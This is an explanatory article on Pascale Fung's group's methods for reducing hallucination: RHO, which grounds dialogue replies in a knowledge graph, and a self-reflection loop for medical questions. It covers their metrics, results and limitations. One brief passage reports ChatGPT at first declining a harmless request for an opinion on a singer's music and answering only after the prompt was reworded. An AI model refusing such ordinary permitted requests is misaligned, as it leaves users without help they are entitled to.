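# Pascale Fung's work on reducing hallucination in knowledge-grounded dialogue and question answering

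## Hallucination, the two tasks, and Fung's research group

Pascale Fung is a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) whose research group works on hallucination in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A hallucination is generated text that contradicts, or is not supported by, the source given to the model or, if there is none, established fact. The group's two main methods for reducing hallucination date from 2023. RHO is a method for knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which the system must base its replies on supplied facts. The self-reflection loop is a procedure for medical questions in generative question answering, where a model answers in free text instead of choosing an option or copying a passage.

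*RHO (ρ)* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of hallucination in dialogue from a conversation about the film *X-Men 2*. The system had a few facts to draw on, including that Bryan Singer directed the film. Its reply named Patrick Stewart, one of the actors, as the director and added "in 2004", a date that neither the facts nor the earlier conversation supported.

*Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from medicine. A model was asked whether Noonan syndrome, a genetic disorder, is hereditary. It answered that the syndrome is "not inherited" and comes from a mutation that occurs sporadically. According to the reference answer, inheritance is autosomal dominant, which means that one altered copy of the gene is enough, so each child of an affected person has a 50% chance of inheriting it.

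Someone who did not already know the answers would have little reason to doubt either reply. But the replies are wrong in different ways, and researchers have terms to distinguish them.

### Kinds of hallucination

An intrinsic hallucination is a statement that contradicts the source, such as one that names Patrick Stewart as the director when the supplied facts list Singer as the director. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement, true or false, that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as "in 2004".

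In her lecture slides *Human Value Alignment and Generative AI*, Fung gives the example of a chatbot that answers from a Wikipedia passage on lowering the risk of cancer. The passage's advice includes not smoking and keeping a healthy weight. If the chatbot tells the user to smoke, it contradicts the passage, so the hallucination is intrinsic. Recommending daily tai chi is an extrinsic hallucination because the passage doesn't mention tai chi. Tai chi may well be good advice, but the recommendation still counts as a hallucination because the user cannot check it against the passage the chatbot is supposed to rely on.

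These terms come from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a review by thirteen HKUST researchers, including Fung. It compares work on hallucination in summarization, dialogue, question answering, translation and other tasks. It takes the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination from earlier papers, applies it across the field, and specifies what serves as the source in each task.

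Faithfulness means that an answer agrees with the source supplied to the model, and factuality means that it is true. An answer can have one without the other. In one conversation from the data that the RHO researchers used, a user asks what else the actress Judy Davis has appeared in, and the only supplied fact is that Davis starred in *The Ref*. The human-written reply in the dataset mentions *The Ref* and *My Brilliant Career*. Davis did star in *My Brilliant Career*, so the reply is factual, but Ji and colleagues class the second title as an extrinsic hallucination because nothing in the source supports it. They also observe that the dataset contains many such additions. A model that learns to imitate such replies learns to add facts of its own.

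*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests on which Fung is the last author, gives an example in which a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This answer is true but unfaithful to the document, because a faithful answer would have repeated the false claim about Mars.

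By 2025 Fung and her coauthors had also narrowed their definition of "hallucination". Bang and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and they no longer count every factual error as a hallucination. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. If the model answers Tokyo, its answer is out of date but consistent with its training data, so it is not a hallucination under the narrower definition. Bang and colleagues argue that judging factuality requires an outside authority, which can be hard to agree on, whereas hallucination can be judged by comparing the output with the model's input and training data.

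Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, and by asking about things that do not exist, which no training data can describe.

Researchers still disagree about the terms. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes the competing proposals. One group would replace the intrinsic–extrinsic split with a split between factuality and faithfulness, while another would treat factuality and hallucination as separate concepts. Fung's two 2023 methods predate the narrower definition of hallucination, and the broader one fits them better. Under the broader definition, the wrong answer about Noonan syndrome is a hallucination regardless of what the model's training data contained.

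### How a model produces a sentence

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes all the text so far, both the user's input and whatever it has already written, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step. If c is the input and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

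P(y₁, …, yₘ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | c, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Every factor measures how likely a token is to come next, not whether the finished sentence is true, though likelihood and truth often go together because true sentences are common in the text models learn from. This may be how the *X-Men 2* reply came about. Patrick Stewart's name must appear near the film's title in a lot of text, so after words like "the director was" the token "Patrick" may receive a fair share of the probability. Once "Patrick" has been chosen, "Stewart" is close to certain, and the basic procedure has no step for going back. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same question can also produce different answers on different runs. The group's later work on uncertainty uses this variation.

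A model cannot calculate with words directly, so it first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that appear in similar surroundings tend to have similar lists. The rest of the model combines and transforms the lists, layer by layer, to compute the probabilities for the next token.

### Knowledge graphs

The facts in the dialogue task come from a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (X-Men 2, directed by, Bryan Singer). The people and films are points in the graph, and the relations are labelled arrows between them. Triples that share a point form paths. From *X-Men 2*, a "directed by" arrow leads to Bryan Singer, and following another "directed by" arrow backwards from Singer leads to *Superman Returns*. A chatbot that follows this path can tell a user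 who liked *X-Men 2* something true and relevant.

Points and arrows can have embeddings too. For RHO, Ji and colleagues computed them with TransE, an established method that adjusts the lists of numbers until subject plus relation comes close to object:

embedding(X-Men 2) + embedding(directed by) ≈ embedding(Bryan Singer)

The arithmetic captures some information about how facts are related that the names alone do not. But the graph embeddings are learned from triples and the model's token embeddings from running text, so the model cannot readily relate the two. Ji and colleagues regard this mismatch as one cause of unfaithful replies, and RHO is largely an attempt to overcome it.

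One can also write a knowledge graph's triples out as words and place them before the conversation, so that the model processes them like any other text. This method doesn't need graph embeddings. RHO adds triples as text in this way as well.

### Supplied and stored knowledge

Supplied knowledge is the facts a model receives in its input, as triples or as a passage of text. Anyone who has the input can check the reply against it. Stored knowledge is whatever the model retains from training in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its calculations. The models that Ji and colleagues tested on medical questions have between 7 billion and 175 billion parameters. A model may hold the fact that Noonan syndrome is hereditary somewhere in those numbers, but a reader cannot look it up there, and the answer does not show whether it comes from something the model learned or from a plausible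 guess.

The two tasks differ here. In the dialogue task, the model receives the conversation so far and a small, relevant piece of the knowledge graph. It has to use the facts provided and add nothing that they do not support. Success means being faithful to the graph, so a good system would repeat a false triple if the graph contained one.

In Ji and colleagues' medical task, the model receives only the question and must recall the facts from its own parameters. The reference answers are used only afterwards, to score the output. Success therefore depends mainly on factuality. The researchers could also have retrieved medical texts and supplied them with the question, which would have made the task much more like the dialogue one. They present their loop as a complement to such retrieval.

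This difference limits what each method can do. RHO needs a knowledge graph that covers the subject of the conversation, and it cannot ground a response in facts outside that graph. The loop depends on the model having already learned the right fact. Ji and colleagues attribute factual errors to a failure to recall relevant knowledge, and they cite research suggesting that models can in some way detect that they are generating something false. If that is right, prompting a model to reconsider may produce a better answer. But if the model never learned the fact, reconsidering cannot supply it, and the best the model could do is decline to answer. Bang and colleagues point out that declining prevents a hallucination without adding any knowledge.

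Tolerance for error also differs. In the survey, Ji and colleagues say researchers accept more hallucination in open conversation than in summarization because users want a chatbot to be engaging as well as faithful. An unsupported remark about a film does little harm, but Fung puts medical misinformation in the highest of her four levels of harm from AI models, "life threatening".

### The researchers

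Ziwei Ji is the first author and Fung the last author of both the RHO paper and the self-reflection paper. In computer science, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who led it. Nayeon Lee and Tiezheng Yu also worked on both papers. All the authors were then at HKUST's Center for Artificial Intelligence Research, which Fung directed from 2018 to 2024.

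Fung later became Senior Director of AI Research at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, where Ji and Yejin Bang worked on *HalluLens* as interns. She is now co-founder and Chief Research and Innovation Officer of AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) and remains a chair professor at HKUST, according to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Pascale Fung*. In *Towards AI that understands the Real World*, a talk for AMI Labs, she argues for world models, systems that learn abstract representations of the world from several kinds of continuous data and go "beyond next-token prediction".

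Fung's public claims for the earlier work were modest. In *Safer Generative ConvAI*, an invited talk in July 2023, Fung (2023) presented the group's research on making dialogue systems safer. In the abstract, Fung called the expressive power of these systems and their undesirable behaviour "two sides of the same coin", and promised only to mitigate hallucination. The self-reflection paper contains a similar admission that its loop "does not entirely eliminate" the possibility of hallucination.

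The RHO preprint appeared in December 2022, ten months after the first version of the survey, and the published paper followed in July 2023. The paper on the self-reflection loop came out later that year. In 2024 Ji, Fung and their coauthors turned to probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states and estimate the risk that it will hallucinate. Their 2025 work on calibration aims to match a model's verbal uncertainty, the doubt its wording expresses, to its semantic uncertainty, which is how much the meaning of its answers varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly.

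## RHO: tying dialogue replies to a knowledge graph

RHO adds information from a knowledge graph to a dialogue model's input, then checks several candidate replies against the same graph and keeps the best one. The dialogue model is BART-base, a small pre-trained language model whose encoder converts the input into embeddings and whose decoder generates the reply from them. Ji and colleagues trained it in about three hours on one graphics card.

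### Putting the graph into the input

Suppose a user mentions *X-Men 2*, and the supplied triples are (X-Men 2, directed by, Bryan Singer) and (Superman Returns, directed by, Bryan Singer). RHO writes both triples as text after the words "Given the knowledge", with markers between their parts, and then appends up to three utterances from the conversation. The next steps add the graph's embeddings, which capture structure that the text does not convey well.

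To do this, RHO must link words in the conversation to the parts of the graph they refer to. FLAIR, an open-source tool, finds names in the conversation and links them to entities in the triples. For example, the tokens "X", "-", "Men" and "2" all link to the entity *X-Men 2*. Ji and colleagues also link words that express a relation.

The graph embeddings come from TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues published in 2013. Training brings subject plus relation close to the object in true triples and pushes the two apart in false triples, which are made by swapping in a wrong entity. In two dimensions, if *X-Men 2* were at (1, 2) and "directed by" were (3, −1), their sum would be (4, 1). Training would pull Bryan Singer towards that point and push Patrick Stewart away from it. *Superman Returns* plus "directed by" must also be close to Singer, so the two films end up near each other.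 Ji and colleagues compared TransE with five alternatives by hiding the subject or object of a triple and ranking the graph's entities as candidates to replace it. TransE ranked the right entity in the top ten 71% of the time, more often than any alternative.

RHO uses these embeddings in two ways. Local grounding gives each linked token the embedding of its own entity or relation:

- w_local = M(e), if the token w is part of a mention of entity e
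- w_local = M(r), if w is part of a mention of relation r
- w_local = 0 otherwise

M converts a graph embedding into the format of BART's token embeddings. All four tokens of "X-Men 2" receive the same vector.

Global grounding gives each linked token, whether it belongs to an entity or a relation, a mixture of all the supplied triples. For each triple, RHO joins the three embeddings end to end:

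vᵢ = M(subject) ⊕ M(relation) ⊕ M(object)

A trained matrix then projects these long vectors into a table K with one row, kᵢ, per triple. If d is the length of the token embedding w, the globally grounded embedding is

w_global = softmax(w · Kᵀ / √d) · K

The product w · Kᵀ gives every triple a relevance score, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the scaled scores for a token of "X-Men 2" are 2 for the triple about *X-Men 2* and 0 for the one about *Superman Returns*. The weights are then

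e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88 and e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) = 1 / 8.39 ≈ 0.12

so w_global ≈ 0.88k₁ + 0.12k₂. The token takes most of its extra information from the triple about its own film and a little from the other one. Ji and colleagues say this gives RHO "multi-hop reasoning abilities". That is a generous description of a weighted average, which does not follow a path from one triple to the next, though it does let a token draw on facts about entities it never mentions.

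The encoder then works with the sum of the three embeddings:

w̃ = w + w_local + w_global

For a word with no link to the graph, the two added terms are zero and nothing changes.

### Choosing among candidate replies

Grounding changes only the input, so the decoder can still write "Patrick Stewart". RHO therefore generates several replies and selects one. It generates them with beam search, which extends the partial replies at every step and keeps the four most probable.

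A second, smaller network scores the finished candidates. Ji and colleagues trained it to walk through the graph one relation and entity at a time, given the conversation and a reply. Its score for a reply R is the probability that it would follow the supplied path, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual steps:

p(path | H, R) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ

H is the conversation so far. In the example, the path runs from *X-Men 2* to Bryan Singer and then to *Superman Returns*. If one reply made those two steps 50% and 10% likely, its score would be 0.05. A reply that mentioned both Singer and *Superman Returns* might make them 60% and 50% likely and score 0.30, so RHO would choose it. (These probabilities are invented.) The assumption is that a reply is faithful to the supplied facts if one can recover them from it.

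That assumption covers only half of the problem, because a reply can express every supplied fact and still add a false date, which nothing in the formula directly penalizes. In the example Ji and colleagues give of successful re-ranking, neither reply contains a hallucination, but the re-ranked one is more complete. Asked about the actress Natalie Portman, the system without re-ranking answers that she starred in *No Strings Attached*. With re-ranking, it adds the other supplied fact, that the film is a romantic comedy.

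### The dataset and the method to beat

Ji and colleagues tested RHO on OpenDialKG, a collection of 13,802 English conversations about films, books, sports and music. It comes with a graph of about 1.2 million triples, and many turns are annotated with the graph path they are based on. Ji and colleagues kept only these turns and used a tenth of them for testing.

The strongest earlier method was Neural Path Hunter (NPH) (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021), which refines a reply after a model has generated it. A classifier marks suspicious names in the reply, and the system blanks them out. A language model then turns each gap into a query, and the system fills the gap with the best-matching entity from the nearby part of the graph. In one conversation about Roald Dahl, a model's reply wrongly credited him with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which NPH replaced with *The BFG*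 and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

NPH can work on the output of any dialogue model, but it repairs only names that its classifier flags. In a test on 500 replies, the classifier found 61% of the hallucinated text. Human raters still found hallucinations in 56.5% of the flagged GPT-2 replies after NPH had revised them. Ji and colleagues compared RHO with NPH applied to GPT-2, the best published system at the time, and with NPH applied to BART. The BART version is the fairer comparison because RHO is also built on BART.

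### Automatic scores

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) introduced FeQA, the measure used for RHO's main result, to evaluate summaries. One program turns a statement in the output into a question, and a second program answers it from the source. If a reply names Patrick Stewart as the director of *X-Men 2*, the question is who directed the film. The source gives Bryan Singer, so the answers do not match and the score falls. Ji and colleagues write in their appendix that the questions come from the source instead, but they ran the original code, so the scores presumably follow the original design.

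QuestEval generates questions from both the source and the output, and checks whether each text answers the questions generated from the other, so it rewards completeness as well as faithfulness. Ji and colleagues added their own measure, entity coverage, which compares names. Its precision is the share of names in the reply that occur in the triples or the conversation, and its recall is the share of names in the triples or the conversation that the reply uses. BLEU, an older measure, counts short word sequences that the reply shares with the human-written reference.

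| System | BLEU | FeQA | QuestEval (no reference) | Entity precision | Entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 + NPH | 10.41 | 40.83 | 42.45 | 95.61 | 33.39 |
| BART | 14.45 | 39.00 | 42.75 | 96.99 | 44.96 |
| BART + NPH | 15.53 | 42.41 | 43.56 | 96.44 | 44.12 |
| RHO, local grounding only | 19.89 | 43.04 | 44.37 | 97.38 | 45.57 |
| RHO, global grounding only | 20.77 | 40.65 | 43.84 | 97.20 | 45.63 |
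| RHO, both, no re-ranking | 20.63 | 45.96 | 46.03 | 98.26 | 50.74 |
| RHO, complete | 19.11 | 47.99 | 46.41 | 98.53 | 51.77 |

The headline improvement of 17.54% is the relative rise in FeQA from 40.83 to 47.99. Part of it comes from replacing GPT-2 with BART. Compared with BART + NPH, FeQA rises from 42.41 to 47.99, or about 13%.

On FeQA, RHO barely beats BART + NPH with local grounding alone and scores below it with global grounding alone. It clearly improves on BART + NPH only when it combines the two. Re-ranking adds another two points but lowers BLEU from 20.63 to 19.11. Ji and colleagues attribute this trade-off to reference replies that depart from the source, so a more faithful reply resembles them less.

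Differences in FeQA scores are hard to interpret. For the same combination of GPT-2 and NPH, Dziri and colleagues reported a score of 28.98, while Ji and colleagues measured 40.83. That gap is larger than RHO's whole improvement, so only scores from the same set of runs are comparable. Studies also disagree about whether FeQA tracks human judgement. Durmus and colleagues found that it agreed with human ratings of summaries much better than older measures did. But *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a later comparison on two sets of news summaries, in which FeQA had almost no correlation with human ratings of factuality (−0.008 and 0.006).

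Entity coverage has a different weakness, which is that RHO's design should be expected to raise it. The method feeds the supplied entities into the encoder and then selects the reply from which the supplied path is easiest to recover, which favors replies that use more of those entities. Most of the gain is in recall, which measures completeness. Precision is more relevant to hallucination, and the share of unsupported names fell from about 3.6% with BART + NPH to 1.5% with RHO. This is a real improvement, though the problem was already small by this measure.

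### Human ratings

The human ratings are better evidence. Ji and colleagues took 100 replies from each system and had three people judge each reply against the triples and the conversation. The figures are percentages:

| Raters' verdict | GPT-2 + NPH | BART + NPH | RHO, no re-ranking | RHO, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 72.67 | 75.00 | 80.67 | 81.67 |
| Intrinsic hallucination only | 8.67 | 9.33 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
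| Extrinsic hallucination only | 18.00 | 15.33 | 10.67 | 10.00 |
| Both kinds | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

RHO hallucinated in 18.33% of replies, compared with 25.00% for BART + NPH and 27.33% for GPT-2 + NPH. Raters also compared fluency, preferring RHO to BART + NPH in 17% of cases and BART + NPH in 12.67%, with ties in the rest, so RHO's replies were more faithful without being less fluent.

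The sample is small. The percentages correspond to 245 faithful judgements out of 300 for RHO and 225 out of 300 for BART + NPH. Ji and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. A simple test on these two counts gives a p-value just under 0.05, but the test treats the judgements as independent, and each reply was judged three times. The benefit of re-ranking is much less certain, because it raised the faithful share by one percentage point, or three judgements out of 300.

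One of the published percentages is also wrong. Ji and colleagues state that RHO cut extrinsic hallucination by 46.74% compared with BART + NPH. Counting replies with both kinds of hallucination, the rates are

- BART + NPH: 15.33 + 0.33 = 15.66
- RHO: 10.00 + 0.67 = 10.67

The reduction is (15.66 − 10.67) / 15.66, or about 32%. Dividing the difference by RHO's 10.67 gives about 46.8%, so the error probably comes from using the wrong denominator. The same method reproduces the paper's other two figures, a 42.85% reduction in extrinsic hallucination against GPT-2 + NPH and a 13.66% reduction in intrinsic hallucination against BART + NPH.

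### Where RHO falls short

RHO received the annotated path for each test turn, so the results measure only how well it uses the right triples. A working chatbot would first have to search the graph for them, and the search would sometimes fail. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, argue that retrieved knowledge can itself lead to hallucination if it does not match the user's question or includes irrelevant details. RHO might be particularly vulnerable to this because it adds the supplied triples to the input twice, as text and as embeddings, and then favours replies that use them.

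The training data is another difficulty, because Dziri and colleagues found that 54.80% of the human-written replies in OpenDialKG mention entities that neither the conversation nor the neighbouring part of the graph supports. To show that reference replies depart from their sources, Ji and colleagues cite a different paper, *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022). In that study, linguists checked 200 replies from each of three other datasets and found hallucinations in 62% to 66.5% of them. Many were opinions or personal experiences, which a stricter reader might not count as errors. Models trained on these datasets usually hallucinated more often than the people who wrote the replies. On one dataset, GPT-2's rate was 81.2%, compared with 62% for the human replies. RHO learns in the same way from the human-written replies in OpenDialKG,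 which the study did not examine.

The re-ranker is also weak at the task Ji and colleagues trained it for. When searching for the annotated path, it ranked the right one first only 20.49% of the time and in the top 25 about 71% of the time. Choosing among four replies is easier than finding one path among many, because the path stays fixed and only the replies differ. Still, the re-ranker's signal is noisy, which may be why raters noticed so little benefit.

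Ji and colleagues publish some of RHO's failures. Given only the fact that Nicolas Cage starred in *Windtalkers*, RHO generated a reply calling it a science-fiction film. The human reply called it a thriller, which that fact does not support either. In another conversation, RHO produced the stilted sentence "The Rise of Theodore Roosevelt has genre Autobiography", which barely rewords the knowledge-graph triple. Other replies leave out some of the supplied facts.

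One of Ji and colleagues' examples of intrinsic hallucination is debatable. The supplied triple was (Todd Walker, drafted, Minnesota Twins), and RHO replied that the Minnesota Twins drafted Todd Walker. They count this as an error because they think the relation should have been "dragged", to match a human reply complaining that Walker "drags the team down". But RHO's reply matched the triple it received, so if the triple is wrong, the error is in the data.

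To address these problems, Fung and her co-authors propose filtering unsupported statements out of the training data and checking replies against outside evidence. They also suggest a control for how closely a reply should follow the graph, since RHO sometimes gives up flexibility for faithfulness. Filtering looks the most promising, because changing the embeddings cannot remove unsupported statements from the training data. As a more general limitation, they note that RHO cannot guarantee a faithful reply because neural networks detect statistical regularities and remain "black boxes".

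Ji and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on 50 test conversations. In one, it at first declined to give an opinion on the singer Luke Bryan's music. With a reworded prompt it answered at length, mentioning the song in the supplied triple and another, "Country Girl (Shake It for Me)", that the triple did not contain. They saw many extrinsic hallucinations of this kind but give no count, so the trial cannot show whether RHO was more faithful than ChatGPT. Even when given the right fact, ChatGPT, a much larger model, readily added others from its stored knowledge.

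### Knowledge graphs with large language models

Developers who connect knowledge graphs to large models now commonly retrieve a relevant part of the graph and put its triples in the prompt as text. They cannot add graph embeddings to a commercial model without access to its internals. Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations*, point out that the results then depend on the prompt's wording, and that the model's stored knowledge may conflict with the supplied facts. They call for methods that rely less on text, including small add-on networks that pass graph information directly into a model's internal representations. RHO's grounding is an early example of a similar approach.

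The text-based approach still produced many errors in a recent study. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) gave Llama-4-Scout questions along with a retrieved piece of a knowledge graph. The model could answer only with entities from that piece or with "unknown", but 46%, 55% and 63% of its responses on three test sets were wrong entities. Sawczyn and colleagues call all of these hallucinations, which is a broad use of the word, since an entity can be in the supplied graph and still be the wrong answer.

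Their remedy resembles NPH more than RHO. A small network trained on the structure of the graph checks each proposed answer, and the system sends suspicious ones back to the language model for another attempt, up to five times. This raised the answers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 13.0 to 14.5 points, to about 72 on two of the test sets and 67 on the third. Most of the gain came in the first round. The checker was also better than a general model at spotting wrong answers, scoring 82.0 on one test set against 59.2 for GPT-5-mini.

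These tests involve short factual answers, not conversation, so the results are not comparable with RHO's. Unlike RHO's test, they include the retrieval step, which Sawczyn and colleagues acknowledge limits their method. If the retrieved piece of the graph does not contain the right entity, further attempts will not produce it, because the model receives the same piece each time.

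## The self-reflection loop for medical questions

RHO depends on a knowledge graph that already contains the right facts. For medical questions, Ji and colleagues tried to get better answers using only the model's stored knowledge. They first studied the mistakes models make when they answer directly.

### Errors in direct answers

They tested five models: ChatGPT; Vicuna and Alpaca-LoRA, two smaller general models built on Meta's LLaMA; and MedAlpaca and Robin-medical, which are versions of LLaMA with extra training on medical text. After reading 250 answers, they sorted the problematic ones into three categories:

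- Fact inconsistency: the answer conflicts with established fact, like the claim that Noonan syndrome is not inherited.
- Query inconsistency: the answer is nonsensical or has nothing to do with the question. Asked whether people in their eighties benefit from repeat heart surgery, a model recommended vitamin C for giving up smoking.
- Tangentiality: the answer is on the right topic but leaves the question open. Asked whether the protein c-Kit might be a target for treating uveal melanoma, an eye cancer, a model described the cancer and then discussed a different protein.

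Ji and colleagues count fact inconsistency and query inconsistency as hallucination, but not tangentiality, which they attribute to the model's failure to reason with knowledge it has. Including query inconsistency stretches the term a little, since an answer can be true and still have nothing to do with the question.

Ji and colleagues also examined whether problematic answers were linked to rare terms. For 100 answers from the general models, they took the main topic of each question, usually a disease, and looked up how often it appeared in printed books between 1950 and 2019. Topics with problematic answers were rarer on average. They call low frequency a "potential cause" that needs more study. Book counts are only a rough guide to how often a topic appeared in a model's training data, and questions about rare diseases may also be harder to answer for other reasons.

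### The three loops

Instead of answering at once, the model first writes a paragraph of background knowledge about the question. In the knowledge loop, a scorer rates the paragraph's factuality:

F(k | D, Q) = log P(k₁ | T(D, Q)) + log P(k₂ | k₁, T(D, Q)) + … + log P(kₘ | k₁, …, kₘ₋₁, T(D, Q))

Here k₁ to kₘ are the tokens of the paragraph, Q is the question, and D is one to three sample questions with good background paragraphs, including one on whether it is safe to take aspirin every day. T combines Q and D into a prompt for factual knowledge that lists "Verifiability, Objectivity, and Reliability of Source" as considerations. The score is the logarithm of the probability that a language model would write this paragraph in response to that prompt. A score of zero would mean the model was certain to write it, and less likely text has a more negative score.

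If the score is below −1.0, the program prompts the model with the score, a statement that the knowledge is "not strongly supported by empirical evidence", and the instruction "Please refine the knowledge to improve its factuality." It then scores the new version.

Next, the model uses the background knowledge to answer the question in one paragraph. In the answering loop, the program uses a measure called CTRLEval to score how consistent the answer is with that knowledge. If the score is below −5.0, the program reports it, describes the "alignment and consistency between response and knowledge" as low, and asks for a revision.

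The last loop checks the answer against the question. Sentence-BERT, a model that converts whole texts into embeddings, measures how similar the two are. If the similarity is below 0.8, the process starts again with new background knowledge. Ji and colleagues call this an entailment check, but similar embeddings mainly indicate a shared subject, so "Noonan syndrome is inherited" and "Noonan syndrome is not inherited" would probably both pass.

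Each loop runs for at most three rounds, except ChatGPT's knowledge loop on the MedQuAD dataset, which stops after one. If these limits include first drafts, the system can generate up to 3 × (3 + 3) = 18 pieces of text for a single question. It can also reach the limits and return an answer that never met the thresholds.

### Two revised answers

One test question was whether end-tidal carbon dioxide correlates with arterial carbon dioxide in babies of extremely low birth weight during their first week. End-tidal carbon dioxide is the level at the end of an exhaled breath, which doctors can measure without taking blood. Vicuna's direct answer was that it "may not be a reliable indicator" because the relationship is not well established in premature babies.

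With the loop, Vicuna answered that the two measurements are positively correlated and likely to be reliable indicators of each other. Ji and colleagues count this as a success because the reference answer also reports good correlation. But the reference limits the finding to end-tidal readings of 30 to 50 mmHg, and the revised answer omits this limit. The revised answer also begins "The evidence from the knowledge suggests", although this evidence is a paragraph that Vicuna had just generated.

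ChatGPT made a similar change on a question about whether the shape of a carotid artery blockage on a scan can distinguish a loose clot from fatty plaque. Without the loop, it answered that it could find no evidence for this. With the loop, it answered that shape analysis "can play a significant role" and mentioned recent studies that used machine learning, without naming any. The reference answer supports a cautious yes, based on five measurements of shape, but does not mention machine learning. The revised answer is closer to the reference, but it replaces a statement that no evidence was found with claims that a reader cannot easily check. GPT-4 also gave a positive answer, without the loop.

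### What the scores measure

The printed factuality formula is hard to reconcile with its threshold. For a paragraph of 100 tokens, a sum of −1.0 would require an average probability of about 99% per token, which is implausible for text that Vicuna generates by random sampling. If the program averages the logarithms instead, −1.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%. Take three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3:

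- sum: −0.69 − 0.92 − 1.20 = −2.81, which fails
- average: −2.81 / 3 = −0.94, which passes

The formula comes from *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023), which multiplies each logarithm by a weight and treats all tokens equally. With weights of 1/m, the sum becomes an average. Ji and colleagues leave out the weights. The instructions in their code repository, *Self_Reflection_Medical*, use the same threshold and refer readers to GPTScore. They don't specify a sum or an average, though an average is more likely.

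It is also unclear which model scored ChatGPT's text. The repository's commands for Vicuna and Alpaca-LoRA set each model to score its own knowledge, but the commands for ChatGPT and MedAlpaca specify no scorer. If a smaller model scored ChatGPT's paragraphs, ChatGPT was revising them in response to another model's score, and "self-reflection" would be a loose description.

Whichever model does the scoring, likely text can be false, so a common misconception could score well and a correct statement about a rare disease could score badly. The program consults no evidence when it describes a paragraph as lacking empirical evidence. Fu and colleagues did test a "factuality" score, but it measured whether a summary preserved the facts in its source text, and the medical loop has no source text to compare with.

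CTRLEval has a similar problem. Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CTRLEval*, designed it for text that a model writes from a given opening on a chosen topic or with a chosen sentiment. It uses PEGASUS, a model trained to fill in missing passages. If X is the opening and Y is the rest, the consistency score is

S = β₁ · log P(Y | X, gap) + β₂ · log P(X | gap, Y)

PEGASUS estimates how likely the continuation is given the opening, and how likely the opening is given the continuation. The weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1, and the part containing the rarest word gets the larger one. In the medical loop, the background knowledge presumably takes the place of the opening. CTRLEval agreed with human ratings of consistency better than the alternatives Ke and colleagues tried, but the correlations were only 0.32 for sentiment and 0.23 for topics.

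The threshold of −5.0 looks lenient for the medical answers. Across the four models that Ji and colleagues kept for the main comparison, direct answers averaged between −1.66 and −3.30 on each dataset. With all scoring and refinement turned off, the averages on PubMedQA were still −1.87 for Vicuna and −1.86 for ChatGPT. This suggests that the answering loop seldom triggered a revision, though averages can hide a few very low scores. The published averages may also compare the answers with some text other than background knowledge, since direct answers have none.

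The scale is hard to interpret. On the *CTRLEval* code page, two harmless sentences about a book receive a consistency score of −7.39, which would fail the medical threshold.

### Results on five datasets

All five datasets are in English. PubMedQA's questions are based on the titles of research papers, and its reference answers are taken from the papers' conclusions. MedQuAD has 47,457 question–answer pairs from websites of the US National Institutes of Health, and MASH-QA has about 34,000 on consumer health. MEDIQA2019 and LiveMedQA2017 come from research competitions.

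The main measure is Med-NLI. SciFive, a language model trained on biomedical text, classifies an answer as following from the reference answer or context (1), contradicting it (−1) or doing neither (0). The published score is the average of these values, not the percentage of correct answers. For example, 60% supported answers and 13% contradictory ones would give 0.47. The sample-level version scores whole answers, and the sentence-level version scores each sentence separately.

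The table gives sample-level scores for direct answers, followed by scores with the loop.

| Dataset | Vicuna-7B | Alpaca-LoRA-7B | ChatGPT | MedAlpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | .4684 → .6380 | .0940 → .4640 | .5850 → .6824 | .2050 → .4720 |
| MEDIQA2019 | .8400 → .8933 | .7226 → .8400 | .7467 → .8067 | .6333 → .7200 |
| MASH-QA | .8103 → .8381 | .7226 → .8363 | .7685 → .7904 | .5629 → .7445 |
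| MedQuAD | .8411 → .8503 | .8104 → .8443 | .8000 → .8317 | .6634 → .8343 |
| LiveMedQA2017 | .5481 → .6731 | .3365 → .5962 | .6442 → .8462 | .2019 → .3750 |

All twenty scores rise, as do all twenty at sentence level. The gains range from .0092 for Vicuna on MedQuAD to .3700 for Alpaca-LoRA on PubMedQA. Measures of word overlap with the reference answers also rise or stay the same. These results are the best evidence for the loop, because they hold across different models and the loop does not use Med-NLI.

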